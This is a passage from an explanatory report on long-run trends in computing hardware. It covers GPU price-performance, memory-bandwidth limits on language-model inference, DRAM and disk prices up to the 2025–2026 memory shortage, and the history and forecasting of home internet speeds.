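| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 7.7 | 30% |
| Price at release | 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 | 23% |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 years | 1.6 | 8.6% |

The speed of the fastest chips grew almost as quickly as the speed of Intel's desktop processors had in the late 1990s, but this time power and prices rose too. The fastest chip of 2007 was rated at 171 watts, and the fastest of 2025 at 1,100 watts. The power trend across all chips is weak, since most are rated at 200 to 300 watts and a standard expansion card can draw only about 300.

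Performance per dollar grew more slowly than speed, at 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31% for 32-bit. These rates are not adjusted for inflation, and Del Sozzo and colleagues could find prices for only two-thirds of the chips. Nvidia does not usually publish prices for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own.

| What a dollar buys | Sample | Period | Growth per year | Multiple after ten years |
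|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations per second | 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 33% | 17 |
| 32-bit operations per second | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 31% | 15 |
| 16-bit operations per second | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 41% | 31 |
| Operations per second × bits | AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 54 |

Some of the growth in 16-bit speed depends on how the researchers define the series. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years and Tensor Core speeds once those were available. They argue that this is fair because ordinary cores and Tensor Cores compete for the same space on a chip. Earlier work by Epoch AI, which kept the two kinds of core separate and covered about 170 devices from several makers, found that 16-bit speed grew by only 36% a year. The combined series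 better describes what users of Nvidia's chips gained, but it is a less safe basis for extrapolation because it includes two improvements that can't happen again in the same format.

### The memory-bandwidth limit

The most serious imbalance is between arithmetic and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its main memory. *XQuant (2025)* explains how to tell which of the two limits a task by comparing the task's arithmetic intensity with the chip's ridge point. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations the task performs for each byte it moves, and the ridge point is the chip's peak operations per second divided by its bandwidth. If the intensity is below the ridge point, bandwidth is the limit, and the chip spends part of its time waiting for data.

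*Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators (2025)* reports that the H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3,350 billion bytes per second. Its ridge point is therefore about 295 operations per byte.

Chips often run far below their peak arithmetic speed when language models write text. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before. A model with 30 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training), stored in 16 bits each, takes up 60 billion bytes and fits into the memory of one H100 chip. To produce a token for a single user, the chip has to read all the weights from memory, which takes 18 milliseconds. It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic takes only 0.06 milliseconds. The chip can therefore produce at most 56 tokens a second for that user. Its arithmetic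 units are idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their speed would make almost no difference to the rate.

Operators can partly avoid the problem by serving many users at once, because the chip can then use each weight several times after reading it. But the chip also has to read a separate set of stored intermediate results for each user's text. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* shows that arithmetic intensity rises with the number of users and falls as the texts get longer.

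When a language model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together, unlike when it writes an answer. In Qwen3, writing requires about 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading, according to *FengHuang (2025)*. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that training resembles reading in this respect. Fast arithmetic therefore helps more with training than with generating long answers.

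The arithmetic speed of chips has grown faster than their memory bandwidth for years. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold. For 16-bit arithmetic, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per unit of bandwidth grew by about 32% a year, or nearly 17-fold per decade. A task that did barely enough work on each byte to keep a chip busy at the start of a decade would have to do nearly 17 times as much to keep a new one busy at the end. At the measured rates, a dollar also buys 31 times as much 16-bit arithmetic after ten years but only about twice as much bandwidth.

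Chip makers have responded with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The bandwidth of one stack rose from 128 billion bytes a second in 2013 to 2,048 billion in 2026, doubling about every three years. Another approach is to keep the data on the processor, since reading from separate memory chips takes roughly 100 times as much energy, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models (2026)*. Two companies, Cerebras and Groq, built chips that relied entirely on on-chip memory, but language models became too large to fit in it, and both companies later had to add external memory.

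Peak arithmetic can also understate growth in useful output. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. One year is too short to establish a trend.

### What survived the end of faster clocks

Clock speeds did not resume their growth, so work that has to run in sequence lost its main source of improvement. Price-performance for parallel work kept growing exponentially because designers found other ways to improve it, though the pace was slower than before, at least at first. GPU price-performance grew 33% a year from 2006 to 2021, well below the 84% a year that Nordhaus found for computers after 1995, although he measured performance differently. The more recent rates of 41% and 49% are closer to his average of 55% for 1940 to 2001, but they apply to chips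 suited to AI.

A 2005 forecast that computing would keep getting cheaper would have held for parallel arithmetic but not for most existing software, which programmers had to rewrite before it could benefit. The methods that replaced faster clocks also have limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates, because many of the gains came from short-term solutions such as using numbers with fewer bits and joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU. Nvidia started joining chips in its Blackwell generation because single chips had grown almost as large as manufacturing equipment can print.

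## Memory and disk prices, and what happened when they stopped falling

Memory and disk storage became cheaper about as fast as computing did until around 2010, although their progress depended on different physics. Main memory, or DRAM, holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. Hard disks are slower but much cheaper per gigabyte, and they keep data without power. Both became cheaper mainly because manufacturers fitted more bits into the same area.

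### Why memory cells are hard to shrink

A DRAM chip stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, which is two conducting surfaces separated by thin insulation. A charged capacitor stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. A transistor connects each capacitor to a wire that many other cells share. To read a bit, the chip switches on the transistor, lets the charge spread onto the wire and detects the small change in voltage. This destroys the stored bit, so the chip has to write it back. Charge also leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every bit many times a second.

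If the wire starts at half the supply voltage V, its voltage changes by

ΔV = (V/2) × C / (C + W),

where C is the capacitance of the cell and W that of the wire. Suppose the supply is 1 volt and the wire has four times the capacitance of the cell. The signal is then 100 millivolts. If the cell's capacitance halves and the wire stays the same, the signal drops to 56 millivolts and becomes harder to tell apart from electrical noise. In a processor, a lower capacitance is an advantage because switching then takes less power. A memory cell needs to keep its capacitance while everything around it shrinks.

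Capacitance depends on the area of the conducting surfaces divided by the thickness of the insulation. Manufacturers can't thin the insulation much further because electrons would leak through it, so they have kept the area large by building capacitors as tall, narrow cylinders. When a cylinder's diameter shrinks by a factor of 0.7, its height has to grow by a factor of 1.4 to keep the same side area. The ratio of height to width therefore doubles with each shrink and is eight times as large after three. Such thin structures are difficult to etch and can lean or collapse.

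### Why small magnetic grains lose their state

A hard disk stores data in a thin film of tiny magnetic grains on a spinning platter. A write head magnetises small groups of grains in one direction or the other. Each bit needs multiple grains because their irregular edges blur the boundary between one bit and the next. To fit more bits onto a platter without adding noise, manufacturers have to make the grains smaller.

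Heat constantly disturbs a grain's magnetisation, and a small grain has less energy holding it in place. The average time before a grain flips by itself is roughly

t = t₀ × e^(KV/kT),

where t₀ is about a billionth of a second, K is the energy per unit of volume that holds the magnetisation in place, V is the grain's volume, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. If KV/kT is 60, a grain keeps its direction for billions of years. Halving its volume lowers the ratio to 30, and the grain then lasts about three hours.

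Engineers can compensate with a material that has a higher K, but the write head must then produce a stronger magnetic field. Perpendicular recording, which reached the market in 2005, eased the problem by magnetising the grains at right angles to the platter instead of along it. A newer method heats each spot with a laser while writing, which temporarily makes a stable material easier to magnetise.

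### Prices since 1980

The prices in the table are not adjusted for inflation. Each growth rate shows how fast the amount of storage a dollar buys grew since the date in the row above.

| Date | Memory, dollars per gigabyte | Growth per year | Hard disk, dollars per gigabyte | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 (disk: 1981) | 8,000,000 | | 300,000 | |
| 1990 | 100,000 | 55% | 10,000 | 46% |
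| 2000 | 1,000 | 58% | 10 | 100% |
| 2010 | 30 | 42% | 0.10 | 58% |
| 2024 (disk: 2022) | 3.30 | 17% | 0.014 | 17% |
| 2026 | 12–15 | price up about fourfold | about 0.03 | price roughly doubled |

The memory prices up to 2000 come from *Storage Trends* (2002), a set of lecture slides that drew on old computer magazines, and the 2010 price comes from *Cost Comparisons*, a list of prices from 2007 to 2010. The last two memory prices come from the blog post *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026), which reports what one buyer paid in 2024 and found in the shops in March 2026. The disk prices up to 2010 are round numbers that Ivan Smith compiled and The Mary Sue republished. The 2026 disk price is a rough estimate that applies the past year's increase to the 2022 price.

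The memory series joins several sources, so small differences between decades mean little, but the long-run rates agree with better data. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses prices that the computer scientist John McCallum collected for 1957 to 2018 and finds that the inflation-adjusted price fell 36% a year, so a dollar bought 56% more memory each year. For disks, AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* finds that the price of storage fell tenfold every 4.6 years from 1985 to 2015, so storage per dollar grew about 65% a year.

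The disk rate for the 1990s is less certain. *Storage Trends* puts the price in 2000 at $50 a gigabyte instead of Smith's $10, which would lower that decade's growth in storage per dollar from 100% to 70% a year. Smith's figure fits better with *historical storage prices raw data* (2007), which gives about $3 a gigabyte for 2002.

Memory prices also moved unevenly within each decade. The amount of memory a dollar bought grew 27% a year from 1990 to 1995 and 97% a year from 1995 to 2000. *Cost Comparisons* lists a gigabyte at $70 in late November 2007, $20 in early April 2008, and $30 two years later.

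### Disks after 2003 and memory after 2010

The number of bits per square inch of disk roughly doubled every year from 1996 to 2003, helped by much more sensitive read heads. Growth then slowed to about 30% a year until 2010 and about 10% a year from 2010 to 2016. Over ten years, these rates would give increases of about 1,000-fold, 14-fold and 2.6-fold. The first slowdown came as the magnetic grains on the disk approached the size at which heat could reverse their magnetization. Perpendicular recording allowed several more years of growth, but the methods meant to replace it arrived later than manufacturers had expected.

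In the second half of 2011, floods in Thailand damaged factories that made disks and their parts. Disk prices jumped, and the effect lasted until 2013. *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping*, a blog post based mostly on McCallum's data, shows a bump in early 2012 followed by slower declines than before. AI Impacts found that disks were not much cheaper in 2015 than in 2011.

The floods can explain the jump in prices but probably not the slow progress afterwards, because a damaged factory raises prices only until it reopens or another replaces it. Density was already growing more slowly before the floods, and AI Impacts thought the flattening looked like part of a longer slowdown. Only three of more than 200 disk makers remain, and demand for their disks has fallen since 2014 as buyers have switched to flash memory, so they have less reason to pay for further improvements.

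Forecasters were slow to allow for this. In 2009 Mark Kryder, known for his research at the disk maker Seagate, calculated that if disks kept improving by about 40% a year, a small 40-terabyte drive would cost about $40 in 2020, or $1 per terabyte, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. At the end of 2022 a terabyte still cost about $14. In 2018 forecasters expected drives to reach 100 terabytes by around 2025, but a year later the forecast was 50 terabytes by 2026. The largest drive in 2025 held 36 terabytes.

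The fall in memory prices slowed later, and without a disaster. In McCallum's data, the price fell by only 15% a year from 2010, compared with 36% a year over the whole period. A second dataset, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, shows a similar change, from 33% to 12%, though AI Impacts could not establish whether the two datasets were independent. If prices fell by 36% a year, a dollar would buy 87 times as much memory after ten years; at 15% a year, it would buy five times as much. A ten-year forecast that extended the long-run trend from 2010 would therefore have been too optimistic by a factor of about 17.

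AI Impacts doesn't give a cause. The difficulty of shrinking capacitors is a likely cause, since it directly limits how many bits fit on a chip. Weaker competition may also have contributed. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026).

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory prices began to rise steeply in 2025. The buyer who recorded his purchases had paid $210 for 64 gigabytes in July 2024, and the same amount of memory cost $950 by the end of March 2026. According to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), the contract prices that large customers pay then rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and another 40% in the third, or about 2.5-fold in six months.

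By August 2026, memory cost as much per unit as it had in 2007, according to charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire that TechSpot (2026) reported. J.P. Morgan estimated that prices had risen more than 400% since the start of 2024.

Higher prices brought very little extra memory onto the market. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4%. Revenue per unit shipped therefore rose about 4.5-fold. Some of this increase may come from a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory, but most must come from higher prices.

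AI raised demand for memory and storage. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM. Producers moved factory capacity to HBM because it earns the highest margins, leaving less for the ordinary memory in phones and PCs. AI companies also bought more ordinary server memory and flash storage to run larger models on longer texts, which require storing more intermediate results.

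Producers couldn't expand quickly enough. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) reports that Chey Tae-won, whose group controls SK Hynix, said the industry's supply of wafers, the silicon discs used to make chips, was more than 20% below demand. He said that adding wafers takes at least four to five years. New plants from Samsung and Micron aren't expected to start production until 2028, and nearly all new investment is going into HBM. The industry had also just come through a slump, which was a poor time to build factories for 2026. Knight's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* recounts that demand had frozen a few years earlier and that Micron was cutting 15% of its workforce in early 2023.

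SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters in July 2026 that 2027 would be the worst year ever for supply and that demand would exceed supply even beyond 2030. In October the company again said it expected the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

A seller has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. But the forecast has some support for its first few years. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Those agreements don't show what demand will be in 2029 or 2030, when the new factories will be running. Knight points out that the industry could have too much capacity if the AI boom ends before then.

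Analysts disagree about how tight supply will be, even in the near term. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said that supply from the leading producers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. The research firm TrendForce instead expects shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter of 2026 as producers expand and move to newer manufacturing processes.

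TrendForce, however, expects DRAM prices to keep rising through 2027. It forecasts an increase of 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 and smaller quarterly increases in 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Compounded, the 2027 increases would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of that year than at the end of 2026. Growth is slowing partly because nearly half of all purchases fall under contracts that cap the price, and partly because phone and PC makers are reaching the limit of what they can pay.

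### Separate physical limits, shared demand

Physical limits slowed progress in disks, processors and memory at different times. Growth in disk density slowed around 2003, clock speeds levelled off around 2005 and the fall in memory prices slowed around 2010, while the price-performance of graphics processors kept improving throughout. A forecaster in 2008 who expected faster clocks because memory prices had fallen for almost 30 years would have been wrong, as would one who expected cheaper memory because disk storage had grown. When different physical processes drive two trends, the continuation of one is weak evidence that the other will continue.

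Demand can still push the prices of all these components in the same direction. The Swiss retailer Digitec found that hard disks cost 94% more in about September 2026 than a year earlier, and flash drives 121% more. The physical limits on magnetic storage had not changed in that year, so a forecast of computing prices has to consider future demand and the number of factories, as well as how small engineers can make a bit.

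Expensive memory also reduces how much AI hardware a given budget can buy. The price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while standard memory was still getting cheaper. IT之家 cites reports that Nvidia is considering stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12 in its upcoming Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more chips.

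TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It also projects that the share spent on DRAM and flash memory will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If both projections are right, the companies will spend about 9% less on everything else in 2027, including processors, buildings and power equipment, even though their total capital spending will be 50% higher.

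## Home internet connections from dial-up to fibre

The speed of a home internet connection depends on both chips and the wire to the house, and replacing that wire can mean digging up a street. Even so, home connections have become millions of times faster since the early 1980s. The table shows how long a 5-megabyte photo (40 million bits) would take to arrive at each connection's full rated speed.

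| Connection | Speed | Time for the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Modem, early 1980s | 300 bit/s | 37 hours |
| Modem, late 1980s | 9,600 bit/s | 69 minutes |
| Modem, late 1990s | 56,000 bit/s | 12 minutes |
| Early DSL | 1.5 Mbit/s | 27 seconds |
| Gigabit cable or fibre | 1 Gbit/s | 0.04 seconds |

Modems account for only a 187-fold gain out of a total of more than three million. The rest came from technologies that replaced them.

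### How modems sent data through a phone call

A modem turns bits into sounds that a telephone line can carry, and a modem at the other end turns them back into bits. A 300 bit/s modem used two tones in each direction. The modem that placed the call sent a tone of 1,270 hertz (cycles per second) for a 1 and 1,070 hertz for a 0, and could switch between them 300 times a second. The modem that answered used 2,225 and 2,025 hertz, so both could send at once.

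Faster modems varied the strength and timing of a tone together. With 16 possible combinations, each one sent carries four bits, because 2⁴ = 16. At 2,400 combinations a second, this gives 9,600 bit/s. Engineers could raise the speed by sending combinations more often or by increasing the number of possible combinations, but the phone line limited both. It carried only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, enough for intelligible speech, which restricted how often the tone could usefully change. Extra combinations had to be closer together, so noise on the line was more likely to cause one to be mistaken for another.

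A formula by the mathematician Claude Shannon combines the two limits. The highest rate at which a line can carry data without errors is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies in hertz and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. For a phone line, B is about 3,100 hertz. A good line had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 35 decibels, which means that the signal was 10³·⁵, or about 3,160, times as powerful as the noise. The logarithm is then 11.6, and C is about 36,000 bit/s.

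A phone line's capacity depends on the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so halving the noise adds only about 3,100 bit/s, or less than 10%. Doubling the range of frequencies at the same signal-to-noise ratio would double the capacity, but equipment in the phone network filtered out everything above the range of a voice call.

By 1996, the fastest modems ran at 33,600 bit/s, or 93% of the calculated limit. They reached this speed partly through trellis coding, which Gottfried Ungerboeck of IBM published in detail in 1982. It allows only certain sequences of sounds, which helps the receiving modem distinguish the intended sequence from a similar one.

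### How 56k modems exceeded the ceiling

In July 1996, Fleishman predicted in *Speed Bump* that modems on voice lines would never get any faster, though he admitted that people should not say "never" about technology. Within about a year, shops were selling modems that could receive 56,000 bit/s over the same lines.

These modems were consistent with Shannon's law because they avoided a source of noise that earlier calculations had included. By the 1990s, most of the phone network was digital, and only the wire between a home and the local exchange still carried an analogue signal. The exchange measured the voltage on that wire 8,000 times a second and rounded each measurement to one of 256 levels, which takes eight bits to record. The rounding errors were a large part of the noise in the 35-decibel figure.

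Internet providers had digital connections to the phone network, so data they sent to customers avoided this rounding step. The exchange turned each number into a voltage, and the customer's modem worked out which number it had been. Using seven of the eight bits in each number, at 8,000 numbers a second, gives 8,000 × 7 = 56,000 bit/s. Uploads still went through the rounding step, so they stayed at 33,600 bit/s until a new standard in 2000 raised them to 48,000 bit/s.

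Fleishman's ceiling was roughly correct for a call that was analogue at both ends, but his forecast failed because providers no longer needed an analogue connection. The new ceiling was hard to raise because the digital phone network carried only 64 kbit/s per call. The blog post *Evolution of link bandwidths* describes 56 kbit/s as the highest speed feasible on a traditional phone line. ISDN, a fully digital phone line, offered 64 kbit/s and later 128 kbit/s.

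### Why DSL, cable and fibre were new technologies

Larger gains required frequencies outside the range of a phone call. The filters that set that range were in the exchange, and the copper wire could carry much higher frequencies over short distances. DSL uses these frequencies, with new equipment at both ends of the wire. For a range of one million hertz and the same signal-to-noise ratio as before, Shannon's formula gives a limit of 11.6 Mbit/s. High frequencies fade quickly along copper, so homes far from the exchange get much lower speeds.

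DSL began at about 1.5 Mbit/s, and later versions raised this almost a hundredfold before the technology approached its limits. Cable companies sent data through their television cables, which are thicker than phone lines and carry a wider range of frequencies, but neighbours share the capacity. Optical fibre carries light and has a usable frequency range of trillions of hertz. Connecting a home to fibre could cost more than ten times as much as DSL, according to *Evolution of link bandwidths*, and was difficult in rural areas.

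The long rise in home speeds consists of several S-curves, and growth slowed or sped up as households moved from one technology to the next. Future Timeline quotes another study's estimates that average access speeds rose from 24 kbit/s in 1995 to 44 kbit/s in 1998, or 23% a year, as modems neared their maximum speed. Growth then rose to 61% a year, and the average reached 781 kbit/s in 2004. Extending the 1995–1998 trend to 2005 would have given about 185 kbit/s, but the estimated average that year was 1,116 kbit/s, six times as high.

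### How quickly households switched

Forecasters predicted the spread of broadband, as people called the faster connections, better than they predicted its speed. In 2002, TFI, a technology forecasting firm, expected half of US households to have broadband by 2008 in its base case and by 2005 in its high case, and thought the most likely outcome was between the two. Evolution Shift reports surveys by the Pew Internet and American Life Project in which 30% of American adults had broadband at home in March 2005 and 42% in March 2006. Adoption was therefore still below half in March 2006, and the high case was too early. The comparison is approximate because the survey counted adults and the forecast counted households.

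A few households kept their modems for decades. AOL, once the largest US dial-up provider, still had 2.1 million dial-up users in 2015. It ended the service on 30 September 2025, but some smaller companies continued to offer it. The Census Bureau estimated that 163,401 US households relied on dial-up alone in 2023, about 0.13% of homes with an internet subscription (cited in Castanet's *AOL's dial up internet takes its last bow*). The copper phone lines that carry dial-up may not last much longer either. In September 2026, Verizon was asking the US telecommunications regulator for permission to end copper landline service in many states (Schofield, 2026, *'A landline is a lifeline'*).

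### Nielsen's law

In April 1998 Jakob Nielsen, a web usability expert, proposed that a high-end user's connection speed grows by 50% a year. This became known as Nielsen's law. He based it on his own connections, from a 300 bit/s modem in 1984 to the ISDN line he had at the time. According to CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth*, he had measured growth of 53% a year and rounded it to 50%. Over the next ten years he measured 49%.

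Jakob Nielsen's later connections stayed close, on a logarithmic scale, to the line for 50% annual growth from 1984. *"Law of Internet Bandwidth" Has Since 1998 Suggested 1 Gbps by 2020* (2013) reports that he had a 31 Mbit/s cable connection by 2010, compared with 11 Mbit/s on the line. In 2013 he had 58 Mbit/s, compared with 38 Mbit/s. This is a good record for a 15-year forecast, although it follows one person who liked fast connections and could choose when to upgrade.

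Nielsen expected connections to improve more slowly than processors, whose performance he took to be growing by about 60% a year. *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2021) summarises his reasons. Telecom companies have to dig up streets and install equipment in hundreds of thousands of exchanges, so they hesitate to invest, and each upgrade takes years to reach everyone. Customers are also reluctant to pay for more speed, because a faster computer makes their software run faster at once, but a faster line does little if the website is slow. New users also hold down the average speed, because they tend to buy cheaper connections.

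Nielsen also warned web designers that ordinary users lagged behind high-end users. According to Usable Web's summary of his article, designers in 1998 still had to make pages work over a 28.8 kbit/s modem and could not count on high-end speeds until 2003. If speeds grow by 50% a year, a five-year delay makes the high-end connection 7.6 times as fast as the ordinary one.

The measured growth rate depends heavily on whose connection it describes.

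| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest plans on sale | up to 2016 | about 60% | 110 |
| High-end user's connection | from 1984 | about 50% | 58 |
| Typical home connection | 1995–2015 | 41% | 32 |
| Speed that counts as broadband in the US | 1999–2024 | 20% | 6.3 |
| Demand per European broadband home | 2003–2008 | almost 20% | about 6 |

The rate for the fastest plans comes from *Keeping Pace with Nielsen's Law* (2016) by Knittle, who worked for the cable industry's research laboratory. The rate for typical homes comes from Deloitte's estimates of their speed, which were about 30 kbit/s in the mid-1990s, 1 Mbit/s in 2005 and 30 Mbit/s in 2015. *The demand for broadband speed* (POTs and PANs, 2024) compares the 1 Mbit/s that counted as broadband in 1999 with the 100 Mbit/s required 25 years later. The figure for demand comes from a study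 that *Broadband improvements show 'Neilsen's Law'* (Advanced Television, 2008) describes as the first direct test of the law against usage in Europe. The study was sponsored by a fibre trade group, which had reason to hope for rapid growth, but it found growth at less than half of Nielsen's rate.

### Extending the line to 2026

From 300 bit/s in 1984, 42 years of growth at 50% gives

300 × 1.5⁴² ≈ 7.5 billion bit/s,

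or 7.5 Gbit/s in 2026. The 53% that Nielsen measured before rounding would give 17 Gbit/s. The blog post *How Cloonan's Curve Suggests Cable Operators Can Extend the Life of HFC* (2021) took the law to imply 10 Gbit/s in 2025, about twice what the line from 1984 gives for that year.

Some American and Swiss providers sell home connections of 10 Gbit/s, but in many places the fastest plan is still about 1 Gbit/s. Growth since 1984 has averaged 51% a year if a high-end user has 10 Gbit/s, and 43% if they have 1 Gbit/s. These rates are close because the tenfold difference is spread over a long period. Measured from Nielsen's 58 Mbit/s connection of 2013, growth would be 49% a year in the first case and only 24% in the second. Growth could therefore have followed Nielsen's law almost exactly or slowed to half that rate, depending on which customer counts as high-end.

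Typical home connections are far slower than the line set by Nielsen's law. Cisco's *summertime and the viewin is easy depending on your broadband connection* gives a worldwide average of 24.7 Mbit/s for fixed broadband in 2015, when Nielsen's line was at 86 Mbit/s. In the mid-2020s the median American connection was a few hundred megabits a second, less than a tenth of the 7.5 Gbit/s on the line. This gap does not refute the law, which was never a forecast for the median user, but anyone who used it to predict most people's speeds in 2026 would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten.

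Home connection speeds may stop growing for lack of demand before they reach physical limits. In an article on mobile networks, IEEE Spectrum argues that almost no mainstream consumer uses need more than 1 Gbit/s, and that several people using several applications at once need a few hundred megabits a second at most. Telecompetitor describes a bandwidth demand forecast whose author doubts the conventional wisdom that top speeds will keep growing by 50% a year indefinitely. *How Cloonan's Curve Suggests Cable Operators Can Extend the Life of HFC* draws a comparison with processors, whose raw speed became less important as a selling point.

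Cisco (2015) expected demand to go much higher. It argued that a household could use 1 Gbit/s or even 10 Gbit/s, mainly to move large files without waiting. Cisco sells network equipment, but the point about files is reasonable, since a 10-gigabyte file takes more than four minutes to transfer at 300 Mbit/s.

Some engineers still expect past growth to continue. In Light Reading's *Broadband access networks on path to 1-terabit speeds by 2040*, John Chapman, a long-time Cisco executive, says that speeds rise 1,000-fold every 20 years, or 41% a year, which would bring home connections to 1,000 Gbit/s by 2040. This rate matches Deloitte's figures for typical homes from 1995 to 2015, but most of the growth in that period came from replacing modems, which can happen only once.

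A 2007 forecast had the same weakness. In *peter lothberg's mother slashdotted*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, Steve listed speeds from 14.4 kbit/s in 1991 to 10 Mbit/s in 2006 and concluded that they rose tenfold every five years. He predicted 50 Mbit/s in 2010, 500 Mbit/s in 2015 and 50 Gbit/s in 2025. The 2010 figure was reasonable for a high-end plan, since the American cable company Comcast had introduced a 50 Mbit/s service in 2008, according to Tech Insider's chronology. The 2015 figure was about 17 times Deloitte's typical speed for that year, and the 2025 figure was at least five times what most providers of very fast connections offered.

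### Edholm's law and an error of arithmetic

Phil Edholm, chief technology officer of the equipment maker Nortel, noticed that mobile networks, home connections and office networks were all speeding up at similar exponential rates. The 2004 IEEE Spectrum article *Edholm's Law of Bandwidth* used this pattern to forecast that, over the next five years, mobile speeds would rise from 100 kbit/s to 1 Mbit/s, home wireless speeds from 1–2 to 10 Mbit/s, and office speeds from 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s.

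A tenfold rise every five years is almost the same as a doubling every 18 months. At that pace, mobile speeds would have reached 1 Gbit/s in 2024. IEEE Spectrum's later article on mobile networks gives typical real-world 5G speeds of up to 500 Mbit/s. The extrapolation was therefore too high by a factor of two or somewhat more, which is a small error over 20 years.

The 2004 article also repeated a claim by Hossein Eslambolchi, then president of AT&T Labs, that telecom speeds double every 18 months, exactly like Moore's law. As evidence, it said that a home modem ran at 1,200 bit/s in 1980 and that the claimed rate of doubling implied a thousandfold increase in 21 years. It added that consumers began adopting connections faster than 1 Mbit/s in 2001.

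The calculation is wrong. Doubling every 18 months for 21 years means 14 doublings, a 16,384-fold increase, which would have taken a 1,200 bit/s modem to almost 20 Mbit/s by 2001. A thousandfold increase over the same period takes only ten doublings, one every 25 months, or 39% growth a year. Even if the typical modem of 1980 ran at 300 bit/s, the doubling time would be about 21 or 22 months. The article's data therefore contradict the claim they are meant to support, and the 2001 speed matched the forecast only because of the mistake.

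### A forecast of 2.88 gigabits a second in 2006

In May 1996 Jack Rickard, the editor of the trade magazine *Boardwatch*, published a table of projections in which home connection speeds rose tenfold every two years, from 28.8 kbit/s with a modem to 2.88 Gbit/s in 2006, a 100,000-fold increase. In the same table, the speed of internet backbones, the main long-distance links, rose from 45–155 Mbit/s to 5 million Mbit/s.

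| Year | Forecast for home users | Average access speed | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 288 kbit/s | 44 kbit/s | 6.5 times |
| 2004 | 288 Mbit/s | 0.78 Mbit/s | 370 times |
| 2006 | 2,880 Mbit/s | roughly 1–10 Mbit/s | 300 to 3,000 times |

The averages for 1998 and 2004 are quoted from Future Timeline, and the range for 2006 covers ordinary DSL and cable connections. The forecast of tenfold growth every two years was already badly wrong after two years. That rate means doubling about every seven months, far faster than modems had ever improved.

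Others at the time were more careful. In a 1997 forecast, TFI assumed that the minimum speed a provider had to offer would double every two years, as was typical of the computer industry. It therefore expected four generations of connection, four years apart, at 1.5, 6, 24 and 100 Mbit/s. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape, said that long-distance capacity was becoming cheaper by a factor of about four every year, but that the local wire to the home was the bottleneck.

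### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

An even larger error concerned traffic, the amount of data that users send. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, an estimate it attributed to UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. AP reported this as something "the government said". Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, wrote in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999.

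Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, spent years checking these claims with his colleague Kerry Coffman. Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* gives these estimates for traffic on US backbones in December of each year.

| Year | Terabytes per month |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

Internet traffic doubled every year from 1990 to 1994. In 1995 and 1996, as the web reached the public, it grew 92-fold, which is one doubling every 112 days. After 1996 it returned to roughly doubling every year. The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days was therefore nearly right for 1995 and 1996, but wrong by the time the government published it.

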